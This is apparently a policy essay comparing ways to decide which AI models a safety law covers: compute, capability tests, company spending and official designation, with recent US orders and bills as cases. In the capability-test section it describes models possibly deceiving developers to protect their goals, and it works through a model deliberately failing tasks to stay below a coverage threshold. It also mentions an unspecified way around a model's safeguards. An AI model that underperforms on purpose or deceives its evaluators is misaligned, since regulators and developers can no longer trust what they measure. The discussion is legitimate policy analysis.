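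Silicon Valley Bank had just over $50 billion in assets at the end of 2017, so it was only beginning to reach the old threshold when Congress raised it. By the end of 2022 the bank had grown to about $212 billion. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Two days later the government guaranteed all of the bank's deposits because it feared the panic would spread to other banks.

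Critics of numerical thresholds can argue that size was the wrong measure. The bank was dangerous because its depositors could all leave at once and its bonds had lost value. A bank with the same assets but mostly insured deposits would have been much safer. Under the $250 billion threshold, supervisors placed the bank in a less worrying class, but the government still had to treat it as a threat to the whole system.

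Defenders can reply that the old threshold would have covered the bank. The Federal Reserve's review, published in April 2023, blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that the looser requirements after 2018 had made supervision less effective. The earlier rules would have required the bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that it would have been about 9% short in December 2022, so the shortfall would have been visible three months before the failure. On this reading, Congress had chosen a usable variable but later raised the threshold too far.

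The case also weakens the argument that official judgement would have done better than a fixed threshold, which would have applied whether or not officials were willing to act. The Federal Reserve could have imposed stricter requirements on a bank of Silicon Valley Bank's size, but it chose light ones. Its 2019 rule sorted large banks by several measures besides assets, including their reliance on short-term funding, and still put Silicon Valley Bank in the least strict of four classes. Supervisors had noticed many of the bank's problems, but the review found that they had been too slow to make the bank fix them, and 31 supervisory findings were still unresolved when it failed.

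The old rules might not have saved the bank. The main stress tests of the time modeled a recession in which interest rates fell, but the bank was hurt by rising rates. A bank can also fail after reporting a shortfall but before correcting it.

The closest parallel with AI is how Congress responded to complaints that its first threshold covered too many banks. It multiplied the number by five, which exempted harmless and risky banks alike. Raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would have the same drawback. AI regulators would find a newly exempt danger even harder to notice than the Federal Reserve did, because banks below the threshold still had to report their finances every quarter, while AI developers below a compute threshold usually report nothing.

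### Between a rule and a standard

Lawmakers can also combine a rule with a standard by using a rebuttable presumption, which applies unless evidence overturns it. Most developers can then rely on the threshold, and officials examine only the disputed cases. If a threshold covers 40 models and a close examination costs $1 million per model, examining them all costs $40 million. If developers contest coverage for only five models, the cost falls to $5 million. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the developer, which has most of the evidence about its model. But a right to rebut does nothing about dangerous models below the threshold, since no developer will try to prove that its own exempt model is dangerous.

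Another design uses two numbers to decide the clear cases and a standard to decide the doubtful ones between them. Koessler and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those figures, regulators expect operators to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

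An AI law could exempt general-purpose models below 10^24 operations, cover all those above 10^26, and have a regulator judge the ones in between by what they can do. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek's V3, R1 and V4-Pro would all fall in this middle range, which contains the models that a single threshold classifies least well. A developer planning a model in this range would know before training that the model might be covered, but not whether it would be. At $1 million per model, widening the range to include 300 models instead of 30 would raise the cost of judging them from $30 million to $300 million, so a government with a small budget would have to keep the range narrow.

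Courts can also turn a standard into a rule as they decide cases. Holmes noted in the Kentucky case that a line may emerge gradually from successive decisions, each of which places one more case on one side or the other. As a younger man, he had written that drawing a line somewhere in the doubtful area was better than lasting uncertainty. This process needs a steady supply of disputes, but there are only a few frontier models a year, and most never reach a court. A regulator could speed it up by publishing its reasons each time it decided whether a model between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds was dangerous. After 20 or 30 such decisions, the regulator would have evidence that the legislatures lacked when they chose those thresholds, and could use it to justify moving them.

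## Triggers based on capability, company size or designation

A law could cover a model because of what it can do in tests, its developer's size, or an official's decision, rather than the compute used to train it. Like a compute threshold, each of these triggers has to track danger, let developers know in time whether the law applies, and let outsiders check. Each will also miss some dangerous models and may go out of date.

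### Testing a model to learn whether it needs testing

A capability trigger comes closest to the purpose of a safety law. A law might cover any model that can find and exploit flaws in well-defended software, whatever its training compute. It would then treat equally capable models the same way, and a model would not fall outside the law because a new training method used less compute.

Nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it. If a law requires tests only for models with dangerous capabilities, a developer has to test its model to find out whether it must test it, and a developer that would rather not know can skip the test. Dean Ball, the policy writer who attacked compute thresholds in 2024, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that such a trigger would give companies a perverse reason not to investigate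 their models or disclose what they find. They add that the public currently relies on the large developers to find out what these models can do, so it would lose a lot if those developers stopped looking.

The duty to test therefore has to depend on something other than the result. A legislature could require every developer to test, but giving all 2,000 models in the earlier example a thorough test would cost $1 billion. A cheap first test would be more realistic. Suppose every model answers automated questions, at $5,000 per model, and only the 60 with the highest scores go on to the thorough test, at $500,000 each. The two rounds would cost $10 million and $30 million, twice as much in total as testing the 40 models above the compute threshold, but the regulator might notice a small model with unusual skills.

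Even a cheap test of a finished model comes too late to guide precautions during training. The developer could test the model at intervals before then, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training. Some abilities may not be settled until training ends.

A model might also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite preliminary experimental evidence that advanced models might deceive their developers so that training does not change their goals, though researchers dispute how well these experiments predict behaviour elsewhere. Such deception could keep a model below a capability threshold, but it would not change the model's training compute. For example, if a law covered models that solved at least 30% of a set of tasks, a model able to solve 40% could avoid coverage by deliberately failing three in ten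 of the tasks it could solve, which would lower its score to 28%.

A capability trigger also requires lawmakers to choose numbers. Suppose the test has 70 tasks and the pass mark is 30%. A model that solves 35% of such tasks on average would fall below the mark about one time in six by chance. The result also depends on how hard the testers try. A model that succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts has a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and a 99.5% chance in 50. The law would have to specify the pass mark, the number of attempts and the tools available to the model. Critics could call those choices arbitrary too, although the score would measure something closer to danger than training compute is.

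A trigger based on capability test scores holds up better over time than a compute threshold in one respect, because more efficient training doesn't weaken the link between score and skill. But once most models do well on a test, it no longer distinguishes between them. A given level of cyber skill may also become less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws that models at that level can find.

### The secret benchmark in the June 2026 order

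President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses a capability trigger for cyber risks. It gives several departments 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the decision and must consult other officials.

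A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval. The process avoids circularity only for developers that ask, since a company that doesn't may never learn that its model qualifies.

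The benchmark measures danger more directly than compute does, but only in cybersecurity. The order would not cover a model that could help an amateur grow a virus but was bad at hacking. A model can be tested before it is released, but not before it is trained.

Secrecy keeps developers from training their models to pass the tests and keeps attackers from learning from them which techniques worry the government most. But it also removes the public notice that a compute threshold gives. A developer cannot work out whether its model meets the threshold, and the order lets officials share assessments only "as appropriate". Competitors cannot check whether equally capable models received equal treatment, and researchers cannot tell whether the tests are good or whether the threshold has moved.

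Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, points out that the final decision rests with an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA has deep expertise in cyberattacks, but it also gathers foreign intelligence and may want early access to capable models for its own work. These drawbacks are tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but if fines depended on the same secret threshold, a company could break the law without being able to know the threshold.

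### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the government restricted two models without using a published threshold. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026).

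The Commerce Department can privately inform a company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often used these "is-informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. It had never used one as broadly as in its directive to Anthropic. Mayer Brown considers the directive's legal basis doubtful, partly because the department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

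The dispute concerned a way around Fable's safeguards. Public reports described by Mayer Brown said that an American company had warned officials about a method that gave access to the model's full cyber capabilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a much milder account, describing the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which it said other public models could also do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the letter gave no details of the concern, so outsiders had little evidence to judge either account.

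On 26 June the department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. Bove (2026) reports that the department relaxed the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic restored global access to Fable. In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

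A decision about a particular model can consider factors that a compute total leaves out. The department could respond to new information about safeguards, treat Fable and Mythos differently, and restore access for selected users first. None of these steps depended on how much compute Anthropic had used in training.

But a competitor with an equally capable model could not tell whether it would face the same restriction. Anthropic claimed that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models. Just Security also reported speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. The speculation is unproven, but the lack of a published test made it harder to dispel. Frederick Schauer saw this danger in giving officials too much freedom to judge each case.

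Publishing the criteria would address much of this problem. Mayer Brown suggests that once the department has identified the technical features that concern it, it could place models with those features in an existing export-control category for new technologies. Developers could then tell whether their models were covered. In its statement, Anthropic likewise called for a transparent process set out in a statute.

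### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the companies that build the most advanced systems. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer that amount only as an illustration. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems. Page reported in The Free Press that Ball joined OpenAI in June 2026. Such a law would almost certainly cover OpenAI.

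One reason for this approach is that some dangers do not come from a single model. A company might fail to protect an important algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems. It might also have one model that is good at long tasks but knows little about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. The two could be dangerous together even if neither would worry a regulator alone. A law that covers the company can address all of these risks.

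A company-based trigger also avoids hard questions about how to count compute. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so lawmakers have to decide whether to count the repeated work twice. If a model keeps learning after release, it is unclear when training ends. And if a developer uses a large model to invent a more efficient design, lawmakers have to decide whether to count any of the large model's compute toward a smaller model built on that design. States could answer these questions differently, but a trigger based on whether a company spent $1 billion doesn't depend on the answers.

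The same test also covers large companies' smaller models. OpenAI's o1-mini could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. A law based on spending would cover OpenAI's handling of both o1-mini and GPT-5, whether or not GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with financial services to explain why the company matters. Regulators can approve medicines one by one because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank's product can suddenly become risky if the bank's internal processes fail. AI developers are more like banks in this respect, because they keep running and changing their systems after release.

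A spending threshold does well on timing and verification because a company knows its budget before the year begins and auditors can examine its accounts. Auditors may disagree, though, about which expenses count as AI research. A company could also try to stay below the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that company, labour and banking law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that the trick would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

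The weakness of a spending threshold is that spending shows what a company can afford to build but is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and its GLM-5.2 later performed about as well on a set of cyber tasks as a leading closed model released four months earlier. Z.ai would have had to spend almost ten times its 2025 revenue on research in a year to reach the $1 billion threshold. A revenue threshold of $500 million would also have missed it.

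A revenue test would miss a laboratory funded by investors rather than sales, but a spending test can cover it. Neither test covers a small team that downloads an open model and retrains it for attacks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities may one day spread to models well behind the frontier, and admit that they have no very good answer to this. They suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient, and possibly creating a separate company-based regime if only a manageable number of firms have such models. They argue that the leading companies would need their own rules even then, because their systems would still pose new or greater risks.

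They also expect frontier companies and their spending to change much more slowly than the models. The leading companies may change slowly, but OpenAI's projected spending on research compute alone rose by 80% between 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a company that now spends $300 million a year would pass $1 billion in just over two years. A spending threshold could therefore cover more and more companies, just as a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models.

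Lawmakers could also select companies based on the models they have trained, then regulate each company's activities as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations. They call this a sensible intermediate step, though it would bring back some of the difficulties of counting compute.

### Official discretion below a threshold

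The European Commission can designate models below 10^25 operations, which is another way to combine triggers. In the second version of the earlier example, a compute threshold caught only five of the 10 dangerous models. Suppose the regulator followed up reports about 20 of the 1,960 models below the threshold and found that three were dangerous. It would then catch eight of the 10 for an extra $10 million in testing.

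That result depends on good information, because 20 random checks would probably find none of the dangerous models. The information could come from AISI's published tests of V4-Pro, for example, or from rival developers or users. However, designation usually comes after a model's release, when people may already have downloaded its weights. A developer below the threshold also can't be sure in advance that it won't be designated. Published criteria, written reasons and a chance to respond would reduce that uncertainty and make it harder for officials to favour or punish a particular company.

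### What triggers the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act shows how easily descriptions of a law can omit its compute trigger. The bill was introduced as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) says it would set obligations "according to what a system can do". The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of the sponsors, says the requirements depend on the developer's size.

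The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counted much as in the state laws. Under the bill, a company that has never trained or begun to train such a model has no duties as a frontier developer, regardless of its revenue or how capable its models are. Among companies that have, size determines how many duties each one has.

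The revenue and spending tests for the higher levels use totals from the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. A developer must pass both tests to reach a level. If a laboratory spent $900 million a year for three years but earned only $40 million in total, it would pass the $1 billion spending test for a large developer and fail the $50 million revenue test. It would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but would not need a safety framework or an independent audit. A capable developer with little revenue would therefore avoid most of the stricter requirements.

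The bill also lets the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security raise the compute and money thresholds, but not lower them. The Under Secretary must aim to cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk and leave out the others, taking account of better algorithms and hardware. If better algorithms make smaller models dangerous, meeting that aim would require lowering the compute threshold, which the bill doesn't allow. For example, if training efficiency triples each year, then after the two years allowed between reviews, 1.1 × 10^25 operations could achieve what had taken 10^26.

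States probably could not fill the gap. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would stop them from imposing new duties on AI developers for frontier transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. A state that wanted to apply such duties to models trained with 10^25 operations or more would have to wait for Congress to act.

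The bill's emergency power also applies only to models above 10^26 operations, so the Secretary of Commerce could not use it against V4-Pro even with strong evidence of danger. The power would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for ending it, and the developer could challenge it in court. This procedure is much clearer than the one Anthropic faced in June.

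The bill would make this the only way for the federal government to restrict models above the threshold on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department might still argue that an export control had a different basis. Obernolte said at a broadband industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November, Saxena reports.

### Keeping a capability definition current

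The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI develop a "dynamic definition" of frontier models, in consultation with the private sector. CAISI would base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks these laws address and update it regularly. The FRONTIER Act's official would have a similar but more limited role with compute thresholds.

CAISI already tests models such as GLM-5.2, and if it published the definition, developers would know more than they do under the NSA's classified benchmark. But the proposal does not specify which developers would have to submit models for testing. CAISI would need a cheap screening test, a compute or spending threshold, or the power to choose models itself. A change in the definition could also bring developers under the rules in the middle of a training run. The FRONTIER Act addresses a similar problem by delaying any change to its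 thresholds for at least 180 days, and CAISI could do the same.

The proposal's aims may also conflict, because the Center for Data Innovation wants the definition both to reflect relevant risks and to cover only a relatively small number of models. If 200 models could each help an amateur make a biological weapon, a definition based on danger would have to include all of them. Keeping the list short would mean going back to selecting the most advanced models.

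Even supporters of a compute threshold expect to need a capability definition eventually. Anthropic's framework, which starts at 10^25 operations, says that dangerous models may come to need less compute to train. A capability threshold may then make sense, it says, but it does not specify which tests to use or when to switch. A legislature could prepare by having government institutes develop the tests now, while the compute threshold still determines which companies must take part.

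Three binding schemes in the comparison below start with compute: the EU AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test gives companies similar notice by counting dollars instead of operations, but dollars are an even less direct measure of what a model can do.

| Approach | Does it track danger? | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | What it misses | How it ages | Compute as a first step? |
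|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests alone | Most directly, if the tests are good | No | Yes, if the tests are public | Untested models and models that hide their abilities | Tests need replacing | No |
| June 2026 order | Directly, but only for cyber | No | No | Other dangers and developers that stay away | Officials can update it in secret | No |
| Commerce's letter on Fable and Mythos | Depends on the evidence | No | No | Dangers that officials do not hear about | Officials decide each case anew | No |
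| Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test | Weakly | Yes | Mostly, from accounts | Capable developers with small budgets | Rising budgets bring in more companies | No |
| EU AI Act | Roughly above the line; more directly for designated models | Yes above the line; no below it | Partly | Models below the line that nobody reports | The Commission can move the number either way | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Roughly | Yes | Partly | All models at or below 10^26; many duties for developers with little revenue | Officials can only raise the numbers | Yes |
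| Anthropic's framework | Roughly | Yes | Partly | Smaller companies and all models at or below 10^25 | Yearly review; may move to capabilities | Yes |
| Center for Data Innovation's dynamic definition | Directly, if the tests are good | No | Yes, if CAISI publishes it | Depends on who must submit models | CAISI updates it | Left open |
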